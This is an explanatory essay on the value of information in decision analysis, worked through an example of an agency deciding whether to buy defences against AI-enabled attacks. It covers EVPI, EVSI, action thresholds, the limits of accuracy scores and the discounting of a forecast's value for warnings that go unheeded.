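# The value of AI threat forecasts that do not change decisions

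## How decision analysis puts a value on information

Governments, AI companies and research institutes pay for AI threat forecasts and evaluations. A threat forecast gives a probability for a future AI capability, attack or accident, such as a 10% chance that criminals will use an AI system to shut down a regional power grid within two years. In an evaluation, a laboratory tests what a model can already do, and a bad result serves as a warning. Both also take up the time of specialists who could be doing something else.

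Whether a forecast is worth that cost depends on the value of its information, which decision analysts define as the expected gain from deciding with the information rather than without it. By this definition, even an accurate forecast is worth nothing if everyone who reads it does what they would have done anyway.

Decision analysis is a method for stating an important choice under uncertainty explicitly and working out which option is best. Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, date the name to 1963 and complain that people often mistake the calculations for the whole discipline. In their experience, most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding the right problem and interpreting the result. The calculations below are easy because the example already specifies the problem.

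### Actions, states and probabilities

A government agency must decide whether to buy a defence against one particular AI-enabled attack. The threat is either real, meaning that the attack will come, or not real. The defence costs 20 and, if the attack comes, prevents a loss of 100. The agency thinks there is a 10% chance that the threat is real.

That 10% is the agency's prior probability, its estimate before any new information arrives. When a forecast comes in, the agency revises the prior to a posterior probability. To compare actions, the agency calculates the expected loss of each one by multiplying its loss in each state by the probability of that state and adding the results.

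- If the agency does not buy, it loses 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.9, so its expected loss is 10.
- If it buys, it pays 20 in either state, so its expected loss is 20.

Not buying is better, so it is the default action, which the agency will take if no forecast arrives. With a threat probability of *p*, not buying costs 100*p* on average and buying costs 20, so buying would become the default if *p* exceeded 20/100, or 20%. The probability above which a defence is worth its cost is called the action threshold. A less effective defence has a higher threshold. If the same purchase averted only 50 of the 100, the threshold would be 40%.

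The figures need not be in money. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) describe a clinic director who must choose between an old drug and a new one, and who can use the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of a good choice and the loss from a longer trial. The method requires a single unit in which losses add up and a risk-neutral decision-maker, meaning one who values that unit linearly, so that losing 100 is exactly five times as bad as losing 20.

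### The value of perfect information

Suppose the agency could consult a clairvoyant who knows for certain whether the attack will come. It would buy the defence, which costs 20, only if an attack was coming. The chance of that is 10%, so its expected loss would be 2. Without the clairvoyant, its expected loss is 10. The difference of 8 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding.

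In symbols, with *a* for an action, *s* for a state and *L(a, s)* for the loss that follows from the two together:

$$\text{EVPI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}_s[L(a,s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[\min_a L(a,s)]$$

The first term is the expected loss of the action that is best on present beliefs. The second is the average loss across states when the decision-maker learns the state before choosing the best action for it. The terms differ only in whether the decision-maker chooses before or after learning the state.

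Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same number using opportunity loss, the difference between the decision-maker's result and the result the best action would have given in the state that turned out to be true. If the agency does not buy and the attack comes, it loses 100 when it could have lost 20, an opportunity loss of 80. If no attack comes, not buying was the right choice and the opportunity loss is zero. The expected opportunity loss is 10% of 80, or 8.

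EVPI is the most that any real forecast can be worth to the agency, so a forecasting project that costs more than 8 is not worth funding, however good its forecasts are. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives a similar example in its section on *The Value of Information and Control*. An agent must decide whether to call the fire department, and its only evidence about the alarm is an unreliable report that people are leaving the building. Hearing the alarm directly would raise the value of its best plan from −22.6 to −6.3, a gain of 16.3. A relay that carried the sound would cost 20, so the agent should not install it, even if it works perfectly.

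The ceiling also depends on the prior. At a prior of 1%, the clairvoyant would be worth only 0.8 to the agency, because there would almost never be a threat to report. At 90%, the agency would buy the defence by default, so the clairvoyant would be worth only 2, for preventing the occasional needless purchase. The value peaks at 16 when the prior equals the action threshold of 20%, where the agency is indifferent between its two options.

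### The value of an imperfect forecast

Real forecasters are not clairvoyants. Suppose a forecasting team issues a warning in 80% of the cases where the threat is real, and also, mistakenly, in 10% of the cases where it is not. The value of its forecast is the expected value of sample information, or EVSI: the expected gain from an imperfect forecast if the decision-maker always takes the best action in its light. (The word "sample" comes from statistics, where the information was usually a sample of patients or machine parts.)

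The agency can calculate the value of the team's report before receiving it, using what Raiffa and Schlaifer call preposterior analysis. The decision-maker first estimates how likely each combination of result and true state of the world is, then finds the best action for each result and averages the expected payoffs over the results.

| | Threat real | Threat not real | Total | Posterior probability of the threat |
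|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8% | 9% | 17% | 47.1% |
| No warning | 2% | 81% | 83% | 2.4% |

The 8% is 80% of the 10% of cases in which the threat is real, and the 9% is 10% of the remaining 90%. The last column uses Bayes' theorem to find how many warnings are correct. The team warns in 17% of cases, and 8 in 17 of those warnings involve a real threat. More than half of all warnings are therefore false, even from a fairly good team, because real threats are rare.

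The best action on each result follows.

- **After a warning**, the threat probability is 47.1%, well above the 20% threshold. The agency buys and pays 20. Had it not bought, its expected loss would have been 47.1.
- **After no warning**, the probability is 2.4%. The agency does not buy, and its expected loss is 2.4.

Weighting each loss by the chance of its result gives 0.17 × 20 + 0.83 × 2.4, or 3.4 + 2.0. The expected loss with the forecast is 5.4, against 10 without it, so EVSI is 4.6. The general formula puts the forecast result *z* where the true state stood in the formula for EVPI:

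$$\text{EVSI} = \min_a \mathbb{E}_s[L(a,s)] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[\min_a \mathbb{E}_{s|z}[L(a,s)]\big]$$

The forecast's value of 4.6 is also the average gain from correct warnings minus the average loss from false ones. Correct warnings occur in 8% of cases and save the agency 80 each time, an average gain of 6.4. False warnings occur in 9% of cases and needlessly cost it 20 each time, an average loss of 1.8. The forecast is worth 3.4 less than a clairvoyant's. False warnings account for 1.8 of the difference, and the real threats that the team misses account for the other 1.6.

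Both figures exclude the cost of the forecast. If the team charges 3, the agency gains 1.6 by hiring it. If the team charges 6, the agency loses by hiring it, even though 6 is below the EVPI of 8. A price below the EVPI therefore doesn't by itself show that a forecast is worth buying, and the gap between the two measures can be much wider. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form*, reworks an example from Raiffa and Schlaifer's book in which perfect information is worth 70 and the experiment on offer is worth 25.25.

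For a risk-neutral agency, 4.6 is both the reduction in expected loss and the highest price it should pay. The two measures differ for a risk-averse decision-maker, and many people would think risk aversion is the right attitude to a catastrophe. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, a paper in the journal *Decision Analysis*, gives an example of two departments with the same aversion to risk. One chooses between nothing and an even bet to win or lose $1,000. The other chooses between a sure $1,000 and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. Over a range of moderate risk attitudes, the first department gains more expected utility from learning the outcome of its gamble in advance, yet the second should pay more to learn its outcome. Anyone comparing the value of forecasts across several agencies therefore has to use one measure throughout.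 The agency example assumes risk neutrality, which avoids this problem.

### When information is worth nothing, and why it cannot hurt

The 4.6 comes entirely from the 17% of cases in which the agency receives a warning and buys. In the other 83% it does what it would have done without the forecast, so it gains nothing. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that a result has zero value if it leaves the decision-maker's original choice unchanged. The value of information is the average over its possible results, so information has zero value if none of those results would change the choice. For example, a forecast whose strongest warning could raise the threat probability only from 10% to 15% would have zero value, because the agency would still not buy.

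The rule applies to every result a forecast could have produced, but people sometimes apply it only to the result that came in. An agency that hears no warning, and so does nothing, has not wasted its money, because it paid for the chance of hearing something else. The forecast was worthless only if no result the team could have reported would have changed the agency's decision.

A free forecast cannot make a lone, ideal decision-maker worse off in expectation. The agency can always ignore the forecast and not buy. Its expected loss is then 47.1 in 17% of cases and 2.4 in the other 83%, which averages 10, the same as without the forecast. Choosing the best action for each result can only match or lower that average, so the forecast's value is at least zero.

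This result is an average calculated before the forecast arrives. In the 9% of cases with a false warning, the agency ends up 20 poorer than if it had never heard from the forecasters, though it was still right to listen. The result also assumes an ideal decision-maker acting alone. An ideal decision-maker knows how reliable the forecast is, but someone who mistakes a poor forecast for a good one may abandon a sound default. When others are involved, they may react to the information, as when an attacker learns what the agency knows and changes plan.

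### Where the idea came from

Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the definitions of EVPI and EVSI in 1961 but did not claim to have invented them. They thought it more likely than not that any particular formula or concept in their book had already appeared in print. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits Schlaifer's 1959 book with the version that measures value in expected money, and Ronald Howard with the idea of measuring information by the most that a decision-maker should pay for it.

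Howard's 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*, also explained why such a theory was needed. Claude Shannon had already built a theory of information for communication systems, but it measures information by probabilities alone. Howard argued that no theory of that kind could capture how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because it leaves out the consequences.

The agency's case illustrates his point. By Shannon's measure, the forecast removes about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the attack. If the loss from the attack were 15 instead of 100, the probabilities would not change, and the forecast would still remove about 0.16 bits. But a defence that costs 20 would not be worth buying even against a certain attack, so the forecast's value would drop from 4.6 to zero.

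Howard's example was a company bidding for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Without knowing its rivals' bids, the company has to weigh a higher profit margin against a lower chance of winning. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it would bid just below it whenever that covered its expected costs, and otherwise stay out. The most it should pay for this information is the resulting increase in its expected profit.

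Intelligence agencies could use the same reasoning. In *A Value for Information*, an article the CIA later declassified, Oldham considered whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of Soviet missile interceptors. Such answers were meant to guide the choice of which collection systems to buy. A funder of AI threat forecasts faces much the same choice among questions.

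### Two assumptions

The formulas carry two assumptions that are easy to miss because they are built into the notation.

One assumption behind EVSI is that the decision-maker always takes the best action. The formula finds the lowest expected loss over actions for each forecast result, then averages over results. If the agency files the warning and does nothing, its expected loss stays at 10 and the forecast has done it no good, but the formula still gives 4.6. A decision-maker's actual decision rule is what it does in response to each possible forecast. When that rule differs from the ideal one, EVSI has to be discounted for the chance that no response follows.

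Raiffa and Schlaifer accepted that it is rarely if ever possible to find the best of all courses of action, and held that the analysis should begin with the decision-maker's own intuitive shortlist. "Best" in the formula therefore means best among the actions on that list. If the agency had overlooked a cheaper defence priced at 5, its threshold would really be 5%, its default would be to buy, and the 4.6 would have been calculated from the wrong set of options.

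The other assumption is that the agency acts at once and has the defence in place before the attack. Public bodies seldom move that fast. Suppose a defence bought after a warning arrives in time for only half of the real attacks. The agency still pays 20 in the 17% of cases with a warning, an average of 3.4, but it now averts a loss of 100 in only 4% of cases instead of 8%, which saves it 4 on average. The value of the forecast falls from 4.6 to 0.6, because the benefit halves while the cost of responding stays the same.

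Acting at once also rules out getting another forecast first. An agency that receives a warning might reasonably commission one before spending 20, and the first forecast then has value because it prompts further investigation, even if the agency never makes the purchase. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a sequential mode of analysis for such cases, in which the decision-maker chooses after each result whether to gather more information, but their book deals only with experiments that are easier to evaluate as a single whole.

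## Forecasts that cannot change the best action

The forecast in the agency example was worth 4.6 because a warning raised the probability of an attack from 10% to 47.1%, past the action threshold of 20%. A forecast can be accurate and surprising and still have no value, even to an ideal decision-maker. This can happen because no result would move the probability across the threshold, because one option is best whatever the truth is, or because the decision-maker has only one option.

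### No result crosses the action threshold

Suppose the agency hires a weaker team, which issues a warning in 50% of the cases where the threat is real and in 30% of the cases where it is not. The agency then receives a warning 32% of the time. Only 5 in 32 of those warnings are correct, so a warning raises the probability from 10% to 15.6%. No warning lowers it to 7.4%. Both figures are below 20%, so the agency does not buy the defence in either case and the EVSI is zero. If it bought after every warning, it would lose 1.4 on average, because the false warnings would cost it 5.4 and the correct ones would save it only 4.0. (Some decision-makers do act on weak forecasts, which is a separate problem.)

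A quick test for this uses odds, meaning the probability of the threat divided by the probability of no threat. A warning multiplies the odds by the team's hit rate *h* divided by its false-warning rate *f*. With a prior *p* and a threshold *t*, a warning changes the decision only if

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{t/(1-t)}{p/(1-p)}$$

For the agency, the right-hand side is 2.25. The weaker team's ratio is 1.67 and the original team's is 8.

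The test is much harder to pass for rare threats. At a prior of 1%, the ratio has to exceed 24.75. A team that catches 90% of real threats and gives false warnings in 8% of other cases does better than the original team on both measures, but its ratio is only 11.25. Its warning would raise the probability from 1% to 10.2%, a tenfold increase that most readers would find alarming, but the agency should still do nothing.

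De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, describe the set of beliefs at which each action is optimal and derive a general necessary and sufficient condition for information to have positive value. The agency has two such sets, the probabilities below 20% and those above it. A forecast helps only if some result can move the agency from one set to the other.

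How likely that is depends on the agency's prior. The table gives the value of perfect information and of the two teams' forecasts at different priors, with the defence still costing 20 and preventing a loss of 100.

| Prior probability | Perfect information | Original team (80% caught, 10% false) | Weaker team (50% caught, 30% false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
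| 10% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 15% | 12.0 | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 16.0 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 14.0 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three columns, forecasts are most valuable when the prior is at the threshold. Even the weaker team's forecasts have some value there, because slight evidence is enough to change the agency's decision. At a prior of 60%, even the original team's forecasts have no value, because the probability is still 25% if the team gives no warning, and the agency still buys.

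*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, in *Decision Analysis*, shows that this pattern is general. The utility value of information is highest for someone who is indifferent between the options beforehand, and it falls as their preference for one option gets stronger. This holds for any utility function, wealth and background risk. The paper concludes that the value of information should often rise and then fall as some feature of the problem changes.

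A worse threat can make a forecast less valuable. If the attack would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the agency's threshold for buying drops to 2%. It should then buy at its prior of 10%, and also after the original team reports nothing, because the probability is still 2.4%. The forecast is therefore worth nothing, although it was worth 4.6 when the loss was 100.

Small improvements in forecasting may not help either. At a prior of 10%, a team with a 30% false-warning rate has to catch more than 67.5% of real threats before its forecast has any value. A funder who pays to raise the weaker team's hit rate from 50% to 65% gets a more accurate forecast but no benefit. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) contains a related theorem that if the information is of the kind least useful for the decision, the marginal value of the first small amount is almost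 always zero.

### One option is best whatever happens

Suppose the agency knows that an AI-enabled attack will hit either the power grid or the hospitals, and thinks the two equally likely. It can buy a specialised defence for one target for 25, or a general defence, such as backups and manual controls at both, for 20. Each row gives the total loss, including the price of the defence.

| | Grid attack | Hospital attack |
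|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 |
| Grid defence only | 25 | 125 |
| Hospital defence only | 125 | 25 |
| Both specialised defences | 50 | 50 |
| General defence | 20 | 20 |

The general defence is the best choice in both columns, so a forecast that named the target with certainty would be worth nothing to the agency. Without the general defence, the agency would buy both specialised ones and lose 50. A perfect forecast would then be worth 25, because it would cut the loss to 25. Adding the general defence makes the agency better off even though it reduces the value of the forecast to zero.

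Small changes to the example can restore some of the forecast's value. If the specialised defences cost 15 each, the agency would still buy the general one without a forecast, but a perfect forecast of the target would let it buy the right specialised one and save 5. No forecast of the target could then be worth more than that difference in price.

Forecasters who study only which target attackers will choose may miss a more valuable question, which is whether an attack will come. Suppose specialised defences cost 25, as before, and there is a 10% chance of no attack. The agency should still buy the general defence, so a forecast of the target remains worthless. Knowing for certain whether an attack was coming would be worth 2, because the agency would have a 10% chance of saving the 20 it would otherwise spend on the general defence.

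People make many decisions of this kind without any forecast. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of turning off the lights when leaving a room, which nobody needs a risk estimate to justify. The paper, whose examples of catastrophic risks include the launch of advanced AI, argues that quantifying risks becomes more important when there are tradeoffs to weigh or scarce resources to allocate.

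One defence is rarely the best choice in every state, because broad measures tend to be expensive. It is easier to find one that is best in every state a particular forecast could distinguish, which is enough to make that forecast worthless.

### There is only one option

An agency with a budget of 15 cannot buy a defence that costs 20. If the original team warned it that the probability of an attack had risen to 47.1%, it would still do nothing. An agency can also be left with no alternative because it has no legal power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, or because nobody has invented a defence. When only one action is available, the two terms in the formula for the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) are identical, so even a perfect forecast has an EVPI of zero.

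At a prior of 10%, the agency would not spend an extra 5 on the defence without the forecast, so the extra money alone is worth nothing. The forecast alone is also worth nothing, but together they are worth 4.6. Anyone funding a forecasting team should therefore ask who could pay for the response, and a finance ministry setting up a contingency fund should ask who would tell the agency when to use it.

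Often there is some alternative, though. Suppose the agency with a budget of 15 could pay 5 for a partial defence that would reduce the loss from 100 to 70. It would not buy this at a probability of 10%, when the expected saving is 3, but it would after a warning. The forecast would then be worth about 1.6. An analyst should look for cheap partial measures before concluding that a forecast has no value. Constraints can also change with time. A legislature may grant a new power, or a forecast may arrive too late for anyone to build the defence.

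### Accuracy scores do not measure decision value

Forecasters usually judge themselves by accuracy, and one of the most common measures is the Brier score. For *n* forecasts, with *p* the probability given and *y* equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) explains that the Brier score, for which lower is better, is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. This is a good reason to use it for comparing forecasters. But the formula contains no action, cost or threshold, so it can't measure how much a forecast is worth to someone with a decision to make.

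The original team catches 80% of threats and gives false warnings in 10% of cases without a threat. A more cautious team catches only 50% of threats but gives false warnings in just 1% of cases without one. At a prior of 10%, the cautious team's warning raises the probability of a threat to 84.7%, and no warning lowers it to 5.3%. If both teams report probabilities updated in this way, the cautious team is more accurate, with a lower expected Brier score (0.055 versus 0.062). The value of each team's forecasts depends on what the defence costs.

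| Price of the defence | Original team | Cautious team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.5 |

The cautious team is more accurate, but its forecasts are worth less than the other team's at a price of 20 and nothing at a price of 5. At 5 the agency buys by default, and it still buys when the cautious team gives no warning, because the probability is then 5.3%, just above the 5% threshold. At 60 the cautious team's forecasts are worth more than the other team's, because only its warning is strong enough to justify the purchase.

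The Brier score is proportional to the average loss across decision-makers whose thresholds for acting are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. It is therefore a reasonable score for a forecasting platform that does not know what decisions its readers face. For an agency with one known threshold, most of that average concerns choices it will never face.

Medical statisticians have documented the same problem. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) found that the Brier score was a misleading guide to clinical usefulness in all four of the common clinical scenarios they examined, including a comparison of tests with treating every patient or none as ill. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) found a similar fault in the F score, which is increasingly common in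 machine learning. The F score combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of real cases caught. In their cancer example, where a missed case can be fatal, the standard version gave a higher score to a test that missed more cancers.

Both papers come from the same group, which recommends net benefit instead. Net benefit is the rate of correct warnings minus the rate of false ones, with false warnings weighted by the odds at the action threshold. For the original team at a price of 20, that is 0.08 − 0.09 × 0.25, or 0.0575. Each correct warning saves 80, so the EVSI is 80 × 0.0575, or 4.6.

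### Valuing research on global catastrophes

All these calculations need a figure for the loss, which is hard to supply when the threat is a global catastrophe. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, notes that published estimates of the value of preventing one range from $10 billion to infinity. He avoids the problem by measuring cost-effectiveness, the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar spent. His formula for the value of perfect information is

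$$\mathbb{E}\left[c^{b}\,\frac{p_0^{a}-p_s^{a}}{p_0^{b}-p_s^{b}} - c^{a}\right]$$

Here *c* is the cost of the most cost-effective measure, *p*₀ is the annual probability of catastrophe with no new measure, and *p*ₛ is the probability with that measure in place. The superscripts *b* and *a* mean before and after the research. The formula gives the most the decision-maker could spend on the research and still get at least as much risk reduction per dollar as without it.

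Suppose the best available measure costs $10 billion and cuts the annual probability by 2 in a million. Research then leads to one that costs $8 billion and cuts it by 3 in a million. At the old rate, a cut of 3 in a million would have cost $15 billion, so the research was worth up to $7 billion.

Barrett illustrates the method with asteroids, dark comets that telescopes can easily miss, and nuclear war. The decision-maker can choose from two measures. Tracking and redirecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion and remove between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible asteroids, but none of the risk from comets or war. Storing a year's food for 7 billion people would cost $1.8 trillion and remove between 10% and 90% of the risk from all three. Barrett drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges he considered plausible and compared the measures under each set.

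| | Chance that food stockpiles are best | Chance that asteroid tracking is best | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war included | 0.8 | 0.2 | $2 billion |
| Nuclear war excluded | 0.001 | 0.999 | $400 million |

Barrett calls the model notional, and the dollar figures matter less than the pattern. Food stockpiles are a broad defence, but they are too expensive to be the best choice in every state, so information keeps some value. When the model excludes nuclear war, asteroid tracking is almost certainly the better choice, yet perfect information is still worth $400 million. If that information has no value in the cases where tracking is better, it must be worth about $400 billion in the one case in a thousand where stockpiles are better. Information that is very unlikely to change a decision can therefore still be worth paying for if the decision is very large.

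Barrett also says that research can have positive value even if the best measure is expected to stay the same. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of the value of information. If research on the $10 billion measure is equally likely to show that it cuts the risk by 3 in a million or by 1 in a million, the formula gives plus $5 billion in one case and minus $5 billion in the other, which averages zero. Research on a measure that the decision-maker will choose anyway has value only if it changes how much they spend on it.

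The method also assumes a decision-maker with no budget limit, who always picks the most cost-effective measure and buys as much risk reduction as possible. Doing nothing has a cost-effectiveness of zero, so it ranks below any measure that reduces the risk at all. The method can therefore help to decide which measure to buy, but it has no action threshold, so it can't show that a risk is too small to act on. It also assumes away the problem of having only one option, since the $2 billion figure supposes that somebody is ready to spend $1.8 trillion on food. Barrett acknowledges that no such actor exists, and that real decision-makers have limited budgets and competing aims.

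### A score for movement in belief

In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which questions about AI are most worth forecasting. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named the events that would most change that estimate, choosing only events they thought at least 10% likely.

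The team turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria for a yes or a no. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team picked a shortlist using their answers and rankings from colleagues standing in for worried experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts answered random selections of the same questions.

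For comparison, the superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times higher on average.

McCaslin and colleagues call their score "value of information". With *U* for extinction and *c* for the event in the question, it is

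$$P(c)\,D\big(P(U|c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U|\neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The team then expresses the result as a percentage of the highest score possible for that person. The score combines how likely an event is with how far it would move the person's estimate. It includes no action, cost or loss, so it belongs with Shannon's measures of information, which Howard criticised for leaving out consequences.

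One respondent thought it 0.5% likely that AI systems would, by 2030, shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, voting, free movement or similar parts of life. The respondent said that this would raise their estimated probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. If it did not happen, their estimate would fall only to about 0.05%. This answer scored 25% of the maximum and is largely why the question ranked first among the superforecasters' 2030 questions.

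The question's value depends on the decision those beliefs inform, although its score is 25% in every case below. If a safety measure is worth taking only above a probability of 20%, no answer would change the choice, so the question is worth nothing. With extinction at stake, most people would set the threshold far lower. At a threshold of 1%, the answer would matter. At 0.01%, it would not, because the respondent should already be taking the measure and should continue at a probability of 0.05%.

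A question with a low score can still be useful for a decision. If someone starts at 17%, about the average among the experts, a question that would move them to 23% with a probability of one third and to 14% otherwise scores only about 1.3% of the maximum. But if the measure costs 20 and averts a loss of 100, the question is worth 1.0, because moving to 23% takes this person past the 20% threshold for acting.

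As the study defines it, the score measures how much beliefs change. A high score is still a reasonable way to shortlist questions when nobody yet knows which decisions they will inform, because a question that changes nobody's beliefs cannot improve a decision. The rankings are unreliable, however, because the samples were tiny, single respondents drove the top scores, and the differences between individual questions within each group were not statistically significant.

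Calculating a decision value from the score would require knowing the possible actions, their costs and their effects on the risk. McCaslin and colleagues describe a later stage that would collect some of this information by asking experts and skilled forecasters which policies would most reduce a risk and what they would cost. The Forecasting Research Institute now lists conditional policy forecasts among its activities.

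## Discounting a forecast's value by the chance of a response

To discount EVSI for ignored warnings, an analyst needs the response probability, *r*, which is the chance that a forecast calling for a change in action leads the decision-maker to make that change. Multiplying the EVSI by *r* works in the agency example, but it can be badly wrong when decision-makers ignore some kinds of warning more than others.

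### The response-discounted value

The calculation starts with the gain from acting. For a forecast result *z*, let *G(z)* be the expected loss from keeping the default action *a*₀ minus the expected loss from the best action in the light of that result:

$$G(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s|z}[L(a_0,s)] - \min_a \mathbb{E}_{s|z}[L(a,s)]$$

If the result does not call for a change, *G(z)* is zero. If it does, the decision-maker takes the best action with probability *r(z)* and gains *G(z)*, or else keeps the default and gains nothing. Averaging over all the results the forecasters could report gives the response-discounted value:

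$$V = \mathbb{E}_z[\,r(z)\,G(z)\,]$$

After the original team's warning, not buying has an expected loss of 47.1 and buying costs 20, so the gain from acting is 27.1. Warnings come 17% of the time, which gives the earlier value of 4.6. If the agency acts on only a quarter of them, the forecast is worth 0.25 × 4.6, or 1.15. A team that charges 3 is then no longer worth its price.

Multiplying EVSI by *r* gives the right answer here because two conditions hold. The response probability is the same for every result that calls for a change (there is only one such result, the warning), and the agency's default is the best action on its present beliefs. EVSI measures the gain over the best action without a forecast, whereas *G(z)* measures the gain over whatever the agency would really have done. If the default is a mistake, the forecast also gives the agency a chance to correct it. With a constant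 *r*, the value becomes

$$V = r\,(\text{EVSI} + D)$$

where *D* is the extra expected loss from the mistaken default.

Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 30%. This is above the agency's 20% threshold, so it should buy the defence at once, but nobody has put the purchase on the agenda. Its expected loss is 30 instead of 20, so *D* is 10. The original team's EVSI at this prior is 7.8. At a response probability of 0.25, the forecast is worth 0.25 × (7.8 + 10), or about 4.5, while *r* times EVSI gives about 2.0. More than half of the value comes from correcting the default, which a colleague could do without a forecast by persuading the agency to compare the expected losses.

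If the agency at 30% has sensibly bought the defence already, a warning changes nothing. All of the 7.8 then comes from cases in which the team reports no threat and the agency can cancel the purchase. The relevant *r* is the chance that officials cancel a defence because forecasters report no threat. That may well be lower than the chance that they buy one after a warning, since they would take the blame if they cancelled and an attack followed.

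### Why an average response rate misleads

Suppose a forecasting team issues some warnings that call for a small fix, such as changing a setting, and others that call for a large one, such as replacing a system.

| Warning calls for | How often it comes | Gain from acting | Response probability | EVSI | Response-discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small fix | 10% | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
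| A large fix | 2% | 150 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Either | 12% | | 0.68 on average | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The agency acts on 68% of the warnings it receives. Multiplying the EVSI of 4.0 by 68% gives 2.7, about two and a half times the true value of 1.1. The response rate is high because small fixes are common, but most of the possible gain comes from large fixes, which the agency usually ignores.

The size of the error is a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If *w* is the share of the time in which a warning calls for a change, and the averages and the covariance are taken over those warnings only, then

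$$V = w\,\big(\bar{r}\,\bar{G} + \text{Cov}(r,G)\big)$$

In the example, *w* is 0.12, the average response probability is 0.683, the average gain is 33.3 and the covariance is −13.6. The first term alone gives the mistaken 2.7. The covariance term reduces this by 1.6, to 1.1.

An analyst who wants a single response rate should weight each warning by the gain at stake. Small fixes account for a quarter of the possible gain and large ones for three quarters, so the weighted rate is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 27.5%. Multiplying 4.0 by 27.5% gives the correct 1.1. The weighted rate is harder to estimate from a track record because only about 17 of 100 past warnings would have called for a large fix, and the agency would have acted on one or two of those.

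Counting responses is also a poor measure of progress. If the agency acted on every small warning, its average response rate would rise from 68% to 85% and the forecasts would be worth 0.2 more. If it acted on 20% of the large warnings instead of 10%, the average would rise only to 70%, but the forecasts would be worth 0.3 more.

Discounting by the overall response rate can also understate a forecast's value, because a low rate can reflect sensible priorities. An agency with little time might skip the small warnings and take the large ones seriously. With the two response probabilities swapped, it acts on 22% of warnings. Discounting by that rate gives a value of 0.9, but the true value is 2.5.

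The discount can also be wrong for a single kind of warning, because it treats the decision to respond as unrelated to whether the warning is correct. An agency may check a warning before it spends money on a response. Suppose it acts on half of the original team's correct warnings and a tenth of the false ones. It then responds to 29% of warnings overall, and multiplying 4.6 by that rate gives 1.3. The true value is 3.0, because the agency avoids most of the cost of false alarms. Some of that value comes from the check, which is a second source of information.

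### The steps of a response

The probability of a response, *r*, is easier to estimate by splitting it into the steps where a warning might fail. Someone with a decision to make has to receive the warning, understand it and believe it. The response has to be within that person's authority and means, and has to come in time. *r* is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding. The figures below are invented for illustration.

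| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A decision-maker receives the warning | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| They understand it | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| They believe it | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| They have the authority and the means to respond | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| They act in time | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Each step succeeds more often than not, but about three quarters of warnings lead to no response. With the table's figures, getting every warning to a decision-maker would raise *r* only from 0.26 to 0.28, while giving every decision-maker who believed a warning the authority and means to respond would raise it to 0.43.

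The probability of each step has to be conditional on the steps before it, because the same people may pass or fail several of them. Suppose a forecast goes to 10 of the 20 officials in a department, and 10 of the 20 can approve a purchase. Multiplying one half by one half gives a quarter as the share of officials who both know about the threat and can do something about it. The actual share could be anywhere from zero, if the forecasters wrote only to junior analysts, to a half, if they wrote only to people with budgets. The second step should therefore use the share of the forecast's recipients who could approve the purchase.

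Each kind of warning also needs its own set of steps. The gap between a response probability of 0.8 for small fixes and 0.1 for large ones could come from one step. If officials can always approve a small fix but have the money for a large one only one time in eight, and the other steps together succeed 80% of the time, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1.

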